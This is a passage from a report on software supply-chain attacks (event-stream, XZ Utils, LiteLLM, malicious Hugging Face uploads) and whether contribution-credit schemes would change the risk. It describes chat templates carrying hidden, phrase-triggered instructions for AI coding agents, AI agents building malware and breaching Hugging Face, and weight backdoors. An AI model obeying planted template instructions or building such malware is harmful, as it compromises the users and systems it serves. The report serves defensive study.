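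In the studies' examples, start-ups buy stars because investors look at them, and some developers buy them to impress employers. One large company offered gifts to people who starred its database project, and an executive later apologised. These cases resemble contribution credit because someone expects to benefit from a public count. A university that gave marks for stars would give its students a similar reason to buy them.

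The people behind the most serious attacks have other goals. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon attributed the surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean hacking group. The TechRadar opinion article *How open-source malware is re-targeting UK supply chains* argues that attackers who once used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency now mainly want passwords and access keys. Databricks found that 1% to 4% of malicious npm packages each month specifically targeted AI developers' credentials.

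Most datasets don't show how common each motive is, because they record what a package or account did but not why. *MAL-2026-10085* (2026), an entry in the public OSV database, describes a package that sent the user's name and details of the internal network to an outside address. It gives the address and the source of the report, but not the motive. A criminal planning a larger attack could have published such a package, as could a researcher hoping to collect a bug bounty from the company concerned. The tea.xyz filler was unusual because the wallet addresses revealed the motive.

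Researchers could fill part of this gap by reading a random sample of flagged packages and repositories and recording whether each one asked for payment, stole something, advertised something or did nothing. It would be best to start before any large scheme gives credit for stars or downloads. A burst of fake stars is currently a useful warning sign, since nine in ten of the repositories that StarScout flagged have disappeared from GitHub. If thousands of students began buying stars for marks, such a burst would usually point to harmless coursework.

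## Case reports of maintainer takeover

In the Databricks count, packages that attackers had taken over accounted for nearly all the recorded downloads of npm malware. Case reports show how attackers gained control, which the count doesn't. In the best-documented cases, the attacker either offered help until a maintainer trusted them or stole a password or key. Contribution credit could plausibly make it easier or harder to win a maintainer's trust, but it has little to do with stolen passwords or keys.

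### event-stream

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small JavaScript package for handling streams of data, in about 2011. He soon replaced it with tools he liked better. But Gulp, a popular tool for building software, had used event-stream in its examples, and by 2018 the package had about two million downloads a week. Tarr owned 422 packages on npm. In the Changelog podcast interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, he described his maintenance of event-stream as "basically ignoring it".

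In August or early September 2018, a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed Tarr, said the package had been useful and offered to spend a few hours a week on it. Nobody had offered before. Tarr gladly accepted and gave them the right to publish new versions.

According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022), the new maintainer made harmless contributions after taking over event-stream. They updated a dependency, added some examples and removed a stray space. On 9 September they made event-stream depend on a package called flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. On 5 October somebody published a malicious version of flatmap-stream, and people who installed event-stream began to receive it automatically.

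CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* gives the opposite order, in which the stranger made a series of meaningful contributions and then gained Tarr's trust. Tarr's account and the dated list of changes both support the order given by Arvanitis and colleagues. The attacker therefore needed only one friendly email and almost no record of contributions to gain Tarr's trust.

The malicious code was designed to steal from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and did nothing in other software. The security company Snyk reported eight million downloads in *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), but most of the people who downloaded it were in no danger. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), Copay first said that it had released no infected version to the public, but later confirmed that it had released several. Tarr thought the attack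 had failed completely, while Arvanitis and colleagues write that it succeeded and directly affected several users.

The attack was discovered because the malicious code used an outdated function. This triggered a warning in nodemon, a tool for developers, and a user reported the warning on 29 October. On 20 November another developer said they suspected an attack, and npm removed the malicious package on 26 November, 52 days after it appeared. Tarr couldn't remove it himself because, a couple of weeks after the handover, he had given up access to hundreds of old packages, partly for his mental health. He included event-stream because someone else seemed to be maintaining it.

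None of these accounts mentions a reward for contributing. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (dominictarr, 2018) complained that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package." He suggested that users should either pay maintainers or share the work, and preferred the second. Tidelift's *event stream 100 million downloads unmaintained hacked* argues that Tarr might have kept maintaining the package if someone had paid him. But Tidelift sells this kind of arrangement, and Tarr had stopped using event-stream years earlier because he thought its design was wrong. Paying for a vetted successor might have helped more than paying Tarr.

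### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools widely used on Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it in his spare time since 2009. Some versions of Linux load part of XZ together with OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, so an attacker who controlled XZ could get into those servers. The XZ backdoor, as the press calls it, was ordinary program code, not behaviour that a model had learned.

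On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch, or proposed change, to the project's mailing list. By April 2022, Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. Then a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that patches waited for years. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related project. Collin apologised, wrote that "my resources are too limited" and added that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

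The complaints became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then told him that "the community desires more" and suggested he hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

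*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that the complainers were probably invented to make Collin give Tan more control. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct link between the accounts, so the evidence is strong but circumstantial. Collin had little reason to be suspicious, because maintainers often receive this sort of criticism from real people, as LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* points out.

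By the end of 2022 Tan could add changes to XZ directly. The *Timeline* dates Tan's first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux put it in December 2022. Tan also took over announcements, answered users' questions and set up the project's new home on GitHub, which gave Tan control of it. On 24 February 2024 Tan published version 5.6.0, with the malicious code hidden in parts of the release that few people would read.

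Przymus and Durieux reviewed all of Tan's contributions and found only eight malicious commits (saved sets of changes). Most of the contributions were documentation and translation, which helped Tan build credibility without attracting much scrutiny. They suspect that Tan used automatic translation or copied from other projects, because few people would know so many languages. They recommend crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that contributors don't earn trust for work a program did.

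Tan would have done well under many of the credit rules universities might choose. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) counts over 500 patches by Tan across several projects. Its figures for XZ imply that Tan and Collin each added or deleted about 92,000 lines between January 2022 and June 2024. A scheme that counted lines would have rated Tan, the attacker, equal to Collin, the maintainer, even though Collin's total includes three months of work after the attack was discovered.

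A more sophisticated score might not have helped. Welsh and colleagues measured how central Tan was in the network of people and files, and found peaks around the times of the important malicious changes. OpenRank, the scoring method that East China Normal University uses, has a different formula but also rewards central contributors.

Welsh and colleagues hope that such measurements, unusual working hours and changes in writing style could serve as warnings. They found two styles in Tan's messages and suggest that two people may have shared the account. This is weak evidence, because their method can also split one person's writing into two groups. Tan had also sent harmless changes at odd hours. Przymus and Durieux are more pessimistic about warning signs because an enthusiastic and skilled volunteer can look much like an attacker.

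Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the malicious code while investigating why logins on a test system used so much processor time. A login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He wrote in his public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), that he was not a security researcher. He privately alerted Linux developers on 28 March, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0, and published the report the next day. The malicious code had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not their main stable releases, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

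The attacker may have been in a hurry because developers of another Linux component were planning a change that would have separated XZ from OpenSSH and defeated the attack. If they had made the change later, or if Freund had ignored the half-second delay, the malicious code could have reached a great many servers.

Collin then had to review almost three years of Tan's work. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), records that he published clean versions on 29 May 2024 and opened a donation account in January 2025. A long-standing contributor became the second maintainer. The attack also brought the project more attention, and Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people active on it after the discovery, compared with 19 in the last months before.

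### Stolen accounts and keys

Stealing access takes much less patience. On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained some of npm's most popular packages, received a phishing email made to look like it came from npm. It asked him to reset his login security so that the attackers could capture his login details. They used his account to publish altered versions of his packages that targeted cryptocurrency payments. About an hour later, a security researcher told him publicly what was happening. "Sorry everyone, I should have paid more attention," he wrote in a message quoted in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, adding that he had had a stressful week.

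Reports differ on the size of this attack. Aikido's *we got lucky* counts 18 packages, while Stiefel and Gile (2025), in *Major Supply Chain Attack Compromises Popular npm Packages Including chalk and debug*, count 25. The United Nations University (UNU) puts the packages' weekly downloads at over two billion, while Stiefel and Gile put them at hundreds of millions. Both figures describe the packages' usual downloads, not installations of the altered versions.

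The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm later that month. Unlike the tea.xyz filler, it spread by itself, stealing access keys from developers' computers and using them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages.

Variants were still spreading in 2026. On 4 August an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and infected nine packages, including the data-storage package keyv, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026). Underhill (2026) wrote of hundreds of packages the same day in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. A day later Muncaster (2026) reported on a worm with a different name in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. These reports may all describe the same outbreak, so adding their totals could count some packages more than once. In late September Antipov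 (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, described a worm that had reached npm and PyPI simultaneously.

Governments also use stolen accounts. Amazon linked four attacks on npm to a North Korean group. *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (Ofonagoro, 2026) points to compromised maintainer accounts as the weakness the attacks exposed.

### LiteLLM, twice in one year

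LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, is the AI package with the best-documented takeovers. In March 2026 attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system installed. This exposed a key for publishing on PyPI, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March the attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys. Datadog Security Labs found that the same campaign had moved through several other companies and tools before it reached PyPI. On 27 March it hit telnyx, a package for telephone services.

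Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the malware because a mistake in it crashed one of their computers. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used the AI model Claude to confirm the malicious code and decide what to do, according to Willison (2026). The attackers responded by flooding the public discussion with bot messages and closing it from a maintainer's stolen account.

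Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) reports an outside analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. But Integrity360, in *when security scanners become the weapon*, reports that FutureSearch discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first upload. If that time is right and the malware was still available then, the download count is too low.

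The same analysis found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's caution that this estimate is a reconstruction of who was exposed and needs independent checking.

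The second takeover began in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key to one of its internal tools. Staff removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how an attacker used the key in October to gain control of all the project's code on GitHub. A malicious version appeared on PyPI on 21 October, stayed there for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins to see which AI models the victims' cloud accounts could run. When Martin wrote, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

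LiteLLM acknowledged that its own release system had "built, signed and published" the October version. The signature correctly identified LiteLLM as the publisher but gave users no protection. Both attacks reached AI developers through ordinary software, and neither report describes any change to a model's weights.

### What credit could have changed

The table compares the five cases with the most detailed public accounts. A dash means that the sources named above don't answer the question.

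| Case | How the attacker gained control | Earlier contributions | Time malicious version was available | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Offered to help | Almost none before the handover | 52 days | An unexpected warning |
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Contributed for over a year while others pressed for a new maintainer | Many harmless changes | 33 days | Slow logins |
| Junon's npm packages, 2025 | Phishing | None needed | At least an hour | Security company's alerts |
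| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing key | None needed | About 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's account | A crash |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposed key that nobody had cancelled | None needed | About two hours | – |

None of the accounts of these five cases describes a reward for contributing as part of the attack. But Jia Tan did the kind of work that credit schemes encourage. A maintainer may eventually wonder why a stranger is spending months on unpaid translation. If hundreds of students were doing the same for marks, the stranger would have an obvious explanation and attract less notice. A public score would also give the maintainer a misleading reason to trust Tan.

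An identity check in a reward scheme could hinder an attacker. Open Source Summer would have asked Tan for an identity document and proof of enrolment, which are hard to provide under an invented name. But Tan could have sent patches without joining the scheme, so the check would have protected XZ only if Collin had also required one before sharing control.

Credit could do more good by relieving overworked maintainers. People complained about Collin because patches were waiting for review, and if many students had submitted more patches, the queue would have grown and the complaints would have been more convincing. Paying a second maintainer, or giving experienced people credit for reviewing, would have shortened the queue. Someone trustworthy might then have held the position Tan wanted. Paying only Collin might have been less effective, since he said his main difficulty was his health.

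Tarr's case also supports rewarding maintenance, but for a different reason. He accepted the first offer because there was no other. If looking after old packages had earned money or professional recognition, more people might have offered. Verified records could then have helped him compare them, because the attacker had so little to show.

None of this would have stopped the theft of LiteLLM's keys. LiteLLM is a company rather than one overworked volunteer, and it still lost control twice in seven months. Overwork may make some thefts easier, as Junon's remark about his stressful week suggests, but a rested person can also fall for a convincing email. Credit might make established accounts more tempting to steal, but attackers can already use download counts to find popular packages, so the additional risk is probably small.

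Model hubs may offer fewer chances for a takeover like XZ's, because outsiders can send corrections to a program but seldom send changes to a finished model's weights. An attacker who wanted trust on a hub would more likely publish good models under their own account first, or claim a trusted name that its owner had abandoned. Credit for uploads would reward that preparation. Requiring publishers to keep the same verified identity for years would make it harder.

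### Which takeovers become case reports

People discovered the event-stream and XZ attacks and the March attack on LiteLLM because of mistakes in the attackers' code or its side effects. An attacker who tested the code more carefully might have escaped notice, and the case would then be missing from the table. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how many takeovers there have been or how long one typically lasts.

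Dramatic attacks also get more coverage. Several academic papers are about XZ, although nobody is known to have used the malicious code against a victim. By contrast, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, all of them their own rather than takeovers. These packages had fewer downloads in three years than the malicious version of LiteLLM had in two hours in October, but a long campaign gives attackers more time to use whatever they steal.

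Successful handovers rarely make the news. Tarr had shared publishing rights before, as npm developers commonly did, and most of the recipients were presumably honest. Nobody can estimate the risk of accepting a stranger's help without knowing how many handovers went well, and a rule against accepting it might leave more packages with no maintainer. Researchers could take a random sample of packages that gained a new maintainer and check how many later published malware.

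In the two cases of earned trust, Tarr handed over event-stream in 2018 and Jia Tan began sending patches in 2021, years before China's State Council asked universities to reward open-source AI. Neither attacker needed a credit scheme, but because of this timing, the cases can't show what a patient attacker would do if one were available.

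## Scans of model hubs and attacks found on them

To take over a software package, an attacker has to persuade someone to grant access or steal it. But anyone can open an account on a model hub and upload a model, so in most known cases the attacker published something new. These attacks are easier to study because researchers can download a hub's public files and examine them.

### What the hubs hold

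Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, counted 700,072 model repositories on Hugging Face in June 2024. A repository is the page and files that belong to one model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, reported around 2.1 million by January 2026. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 on 26 November 2026. During 2026, the hub gained between 3,500 and 4,000 repositories a day. If 10,000 students each uploaded one model for a course mark, they would add about as many as the hub already gains in three days.

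Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) found in *The AI Community Building the Future?* that over 70% of the models on Hugging Face had no downloads, while 1% of them accounted for 99% of downloads. Most filler would presumably end up among the unused models. If the same proportions hold today, checking the most popular 1%, or about 33,000 models, would cover nearly all downloads.

Few models come with a description of what might go wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 456,545 models with public, ready-to-use files and found that developers had reported any kind of evaluation for 15.9% of them and had described risks, limitations or biases for only 2.2%, or about 10,000 models. Many of the others were probably experiments not meant for others to use. In an earlier study by Hugging Face, people said that the risk section was the longest and hardest part of a model card, the page that describes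 a model. People have uploaded nearly four-fifths of today's models since June 2024, so these percentages may have changed.

The researchers then looked more closely at 7,902 models that had enough information and met two common definitions of open source. Developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to document risks, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as a model's age and popularity. The two-task model predicts this when k is negative and the tasks help each other, since someone who has tested a model knows more about its weaknesses. Another possible explanation is that careful developers tend to do both.

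But among the 789 of these models that had entered the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have any documentation of risks. The leaderboard gave credit for test scores but not for documentation, so one would expect this pattern if credit drew effort away from care.

It is the most direct evidence on that prediction from a model hub, but it compares different developers at one time, so it does not show that anyone documented less after entering a leaderboard. The top of a leaderboard may instead attract people who quickly adjust or combine other people's models and leave the documentation to the original developer. Comparing the same developers' leaderboard entries with their other models would help to separate these explanations. A section on bias and limitations is also only a rough sign of care about security, and an attacker can copy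 one from elsewhere.

### Models that bring their own code

If a developer invents a new structure for a model, users need the code that defines it as well as the weights. Many developers put that code in the repository, and the user's computer runs it while loading the model if the user has allowed this. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%). The share was higher on two smaller hubs, OpenCSG (3.20%) and ModelScope (4.65%). However, the researchers collected only 68,736 ModelScope repositories, and the hub reported over 170,000 models in March 2026.

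Nearly all of this code was presumably written without malicious intent. The researchers ran several programs that look for insecure coding habits. One of them, Bandit, raised at least one warning for 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with their own code, but 78% of those warnings concerned a single low-risk habit in how programmers check for errors. Another, Semgrep, flagged fewer repositories (4.6%) but for more serious weaknesses, mostly unsafe ways of loading saved data. An attacker might one day exploit such a weakness, but its presence does not mean that the person who uploaded the model was an attacker.

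The study also counted new repositories of this kind each month, and the peaks show how upload counts could mislead anyone using them to evaluate a credit scheme. Hugging Face gained 3,405 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 4,898 in April, when Meta and Alibaba both released major models. Siddiq and colleagues only infer from the timing that these releases caused the peaks, but the explanation is plausible because a popular new model gives thousands of people something to adapt. OpenCSG gained 3,863 such repositories in August 2024 and three in September. The researchers attribute the peak to a new feature for copying repositories in bulk from other sites, and the collapse to a rebuild of the hub's systems.

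Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 flagged models from a database kept by Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, and looked for them in public code. They found 3,757 of the models (22%) in 5,040 code repositories. Flagged models are not necessarily malicious, since the one with the most references was a tiny model that Hugging Face itself publishes for automatic testing.

Of the 419 derivative models that the researchers traced, 43 (about 10%) were also flagged. The true share may be higher, because in the one model family they describe in detail, most of the 24 derivatives had not been scanned and only four had moved to a weights-only format. Still, someone who fine-tunes a model and saves the result in a new file can unknowingly drop a malicious file that came with the original. A backdoor in the weights would be harder to remove this way, because the derivative starts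 from those weights.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

In November 2026 Düzgün, who writes for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Two accounts had uploaded them, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the following day. All five were in GGUF, a format for compressed models. Their publishers advertised them as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the model's safety limits. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 uncensored models on the hub in July, so attackers had plenty of demand to exploit.

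The scanner checks a file, without running it, for hidden instructions in the chat template and for extra data that is not part of the model. Two of the five models had a remote-access program packed into the file. At first, nothing in these models prompted users to run it. On 26 November, the day of the scan, the publisher changed the templates so that the models' replies would include a request to run a command that started the program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that anyone who downloaded these models earlier received the program without the request to run it. The two models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. The figure of "2400+ victims" in Malspark's headline is almost certainly too high, and Düzgün's own text explains that the hub counts downloads, not people.

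The other three models had hidden instructions for AI coding agents in their templates, which took effect when the user typed a common phrase. Because the models misbehaved only after this trigger, a user could easily mistake the instructions for a backdoor in the weights.

The total of five is a minimum. The scanner was built for the GGUF format and for templates, so it did not check for malicious pickle files or harmful code supplied alongside a model. It also did not test what any model had learned. The scan covered public repositories on a single day, and the total excludes attackers whose models Hugging Face had already removed. If the publisher had changed the two templates a day later, a scanner that checked only templates would have passed both models as clean.

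Copies on other sites are missing as well. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day, Ollama, another site for downloading models, still offered an identical copy of one of the malicious files, which had been downloaded 173 times there.

### The problem of false alarms

Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner would mostly raise false alarms. If a scanner caught all five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms, and only about one alert in 650 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 14 weeks of full-time work to check them all. For half of the alerts to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 650,000 harmless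 models.

Real tools can be much worse than this. The lower error rate that Guo and colleagues give for PyPI malware detectors is 15%. At that rate, a scanner would wrongly flag about 490,000 model repositories.

Two changes could make the number of false alarms manageable. The first is to scan uploads as they arrive. With 4,000 new repositories a day and the same 0.1% error rate, the scanner would raise about four false alarms a day, which one person could review in a morning. Changes to existing models would add more. The second is to run a different test on the models the scanner flags. If that test also wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless models, and its errors were independent of the scanner's, only about three of the 3,270 false alarms would remain. In practice the errors often overlap, because both tests tend to flag unusual but harmless models.

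A credit scheme would increase false alarms in proportion to the uploads it attracted. If it also attracted more attackers, each alert would be more likely to be real.

### Why other counts are thousands of times higher

The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is about ten thousand times as many models as Düzgün found, but the two figures count different things. The table shows how the number falls as the definition narrows.

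| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Models or repositories |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, citing Protect AI | Any "unsafe or suspicious" issue | About 51,700 |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Code that may run when the model loads | 36,697 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Listed in Protect AI's database under one of three kinds of threat, January 2026 | 16,977 |
| Düzgün | Harmful templates or hidden programs, November 2026 | 5 |

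Nguyen and colleagues report that Protect AI's database held four million scans of 1.4 million repositories in April 2025. The Next Web says that Protect AI had examined more than four million models, but Hugging Face had far fewer than that at the time, so this figure probably counts each version of a model separately. If the 51,700 models are from the same period, about 3.7% of the repositories had some issue, which could be as minor as a file format that allows code.

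The problem of malicious models on Hugging Face may well have "scaled", as The Next Web concludes, but the total number of suspicious issues is poor evidence for it. The number of models has more than quadrupled since mid-2024, so the total would have risen even if the share of attackers had stayed the same or fallen somewhat.

heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two models from 2025 that contained malicious code and got past the hub's scanners. The one the researchers examined looked like a proof of concept, so its maker may have wanted to test the method rather than hurt anyone. ReversingLabs, which found the two models, still calls them malicious. This is reasonable from a user's point of view, since the code could run regardless of its author's intent. But researchers who want to know whether credit attracts attackers would need to count such tests separately.

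### The fake Privacy Filter

The clearest known use of fake popularity in a model hub attack was in May 2026. After OpenAI published an open model called Privacy Filter, an account named Open-OSS put up a repository called privacy-filter. Its model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's document about the model. The main difference was an added instruction to run a file from the repository. On Windows, that file secretly downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

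The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. It received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the repository.

HiddenLayer then examined the 667 accounts behind the likes. Of these, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and some digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and some digits. Together, they make up 98.5% of the accounts. Real people also choose names like these, so the pattern would prove little about one account, but 98.5% is far more than one would expect among genuine users. HiddenLayer concludes that both numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated".

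The downloads look just as strange, at nearly four per second for 18 hours and about 366 per like. If bots made most of them, those downloads infected nobody, and the number of victims could be a tiny fraction of 244,000. The attack also worked only on Windows, and only if a person ran the file. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people it reached.

The inflated numbers certainly put a malicious repository where anyone browsing the hub would see it first. By contrast, very few of the fake-star campaigns on GitHub got a repository onto the trending page. The likes may also have been cheap. At the 2024 prices for fake GitHub stars, 667 would have cost between $67 and $1,334, though likes on Hugging Face may have a different price, and the attacker may have owned the accounts.

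The case is consistent with Shen and Sood's experiments, in which faked popularity brought Python packages no detectable new users. The increases in those experiments were too small to put a package at the top of any list, while this attacker apparently added hundreds of likes and perhaps over 200,000 downloads. Faked numbers are most likely to matter when they affect a hub's ranking, because users can follow the ranking without looking at the numbers.

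The copied model card is just as much a problem for credit schemes. A scheme that rewarded thorough documentation would have rated this repository highly, because OpenAI had written the documentation. To detect the copying, a grader would have had to compare the card with others or check who the publisher was.

The attackers may have been practising before May. Some of the accounts that liked the repository also followed another account, anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious code on 24 April. Those repositories had names taken from well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. HiddenLayer also found that the attackers shared a server with a group that had used typosquatting on npm, and suggests that the two campaigns may be connected. If so, the same people are using both model hubs and package registries to reach the same victims.

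### Mining, stolen keys and spam

Unlike the fake Privacy Filter, which was meant to steal passwords, a campaign that began in September 2026 was meant to hijack other people's computing power. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The repositories were presented as small test versions of Qwen2, a model family from Alibaba. They relied on users letting a model run its own code, and the hub's scanners did not detect them.

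The campaign's most popular upload contained no model, only a program that mined cryptocurrency on the user's server. It accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security warns that downloads are not the same as infections, and the attacker's small earnings support this. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download across the campaign. Nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster started mining together and stopped six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

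Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories from the same campaign appeared within days. One copy of the main malicious repository was still online when Antipov wrote. An identity check might slow this sort of attacker, because each new account would need a new identity.

On 24 November an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model that stole access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by JFrog, which could follow the attack closely because the agent had infected itself. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and posted its keys online. Five hours later the same account, since renamed, published a second fake model, which contained no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's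 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. The attack failed, but the agent built, uploaded and tested several versions in an afternoon, so attackers no longer need much time or help to publish in volume.

The largest wave of malicious uploads so far contained hardly any AI. On 1 December JFrog reported 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that advertised cheats for computer games and led visitors towards malware. The pages were Spaces, which normally let people try out a model but can also hold an ordinary website. They were linked to 1,559 repositories on GitHub. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that the GitHub accounts had traded around 340,000 stars among themselves, or some 200 for each repository. That is about 6% of the fake stars that He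 and colleagues found in five and a half years, and the attackers gathered them in only a couple of weeks without buying any. JFrog has no count of victims.

The GitHub accounts in this campaign were new, but the 175 Hugging Face accounts were older. Most dated from 2025, and JFrog thinks attackers had hijacked some of them. An account's age is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

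An attacker can also acquire a trusted name without hacking anything. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when somebody deletes an account on Hugging Face, a stranger may be able to register the same name. Software that downloads the old model by name could then receive the stranger's model instead. Unit 42 demonstrated this to warn hubs and cloud companies. Models that students publish for a course would be exposed to the same attack if the students deleted their accounts after graduating, but few would have enough users to be worth an attacker's effort.

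Some criminals use a hub only for storage. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) describes thousands of variants of a malicious Android app that attackers kept on Hugging Face. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes an attacker who spread malware through npm and saved the stolen data in private datasets on the hub. Neither case threatened people who were looking for a model. Reports of "malware on Hugging Face" often include cases like these, which is another reason to be careful with totals.

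An attack on the hub itself could do far more damage than a fake upload, because the intruder might be able to alter models that people already trust. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Backdoors in the weights

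Every attack on users described so far used a malicious file, a misleading page or instructions that a person could read. None depended on behavior trained into the weights, and several involved no weights.

Some sources use the word "backdoor" for things other than learned bad behaviour. Antipov uses it for programs in some of the fake Qwen2 repositories that gave the attacker remote access to the server. Protect AI's database has a category called "backdoor", which Nguyen and colleagues describe as hidden changes to a model's architecture, the set of calculations that it performs on its inputs. Such a change can respond to a trigger, as a learned backdoor does, but an inspector can look for it in the model's structure, whereas a learned backdoor is spread through the weights. The number of models in that category would therefore not measure how many have learned bad behaviour.

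People can upload altered weights to a model hub. In a 2023 demonstration, Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J, so that it named the wrong man as the first on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edit inserted one false fact and used no hidden trigger phrase.

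The attacks that people have caught are weak evidence of how common backdoored weights are. People eventually notice malware that steals passwords because it contacts a server or crashes a computer, as the cases on package registries showed. A model that writes insecure code after a certain phrase does neither, so the user would see only some bad code, which ordinary models also produce.

There are also reasons to think that criminals have had little use for model backdoors so far. Stealing passwords with a bundled program is easy and pays at once, while someone who planted a backdoor in a model would have to wait for a company to install it and then find a way to profit. A government that wanted lasting access to a particular target might accept the wait. Attackers do also adopt methods from published research. Düzgün notes that in July 2025 Pillar Security showed how to hide instructions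 in chat templates. By November 2026, attackers were using this method in real attacks.

A thorough search of a hub for backdoored weights would be expensive but possible. Microsoft's scanner has to run each model, not just read its files. If each test took ten minutes on one graphics processor, testing all 3.27 million repositories would take about 62 years, or 23 days on a thousand processors. Testing the most popular 1% would take about 5,500 hours, or less than three days on a hundred processors. Large models would take longer. False alarms would also be a problem, because nobody can tell whether a flagged model really has a backdoor by reading its weights.

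### What credit had to do with it

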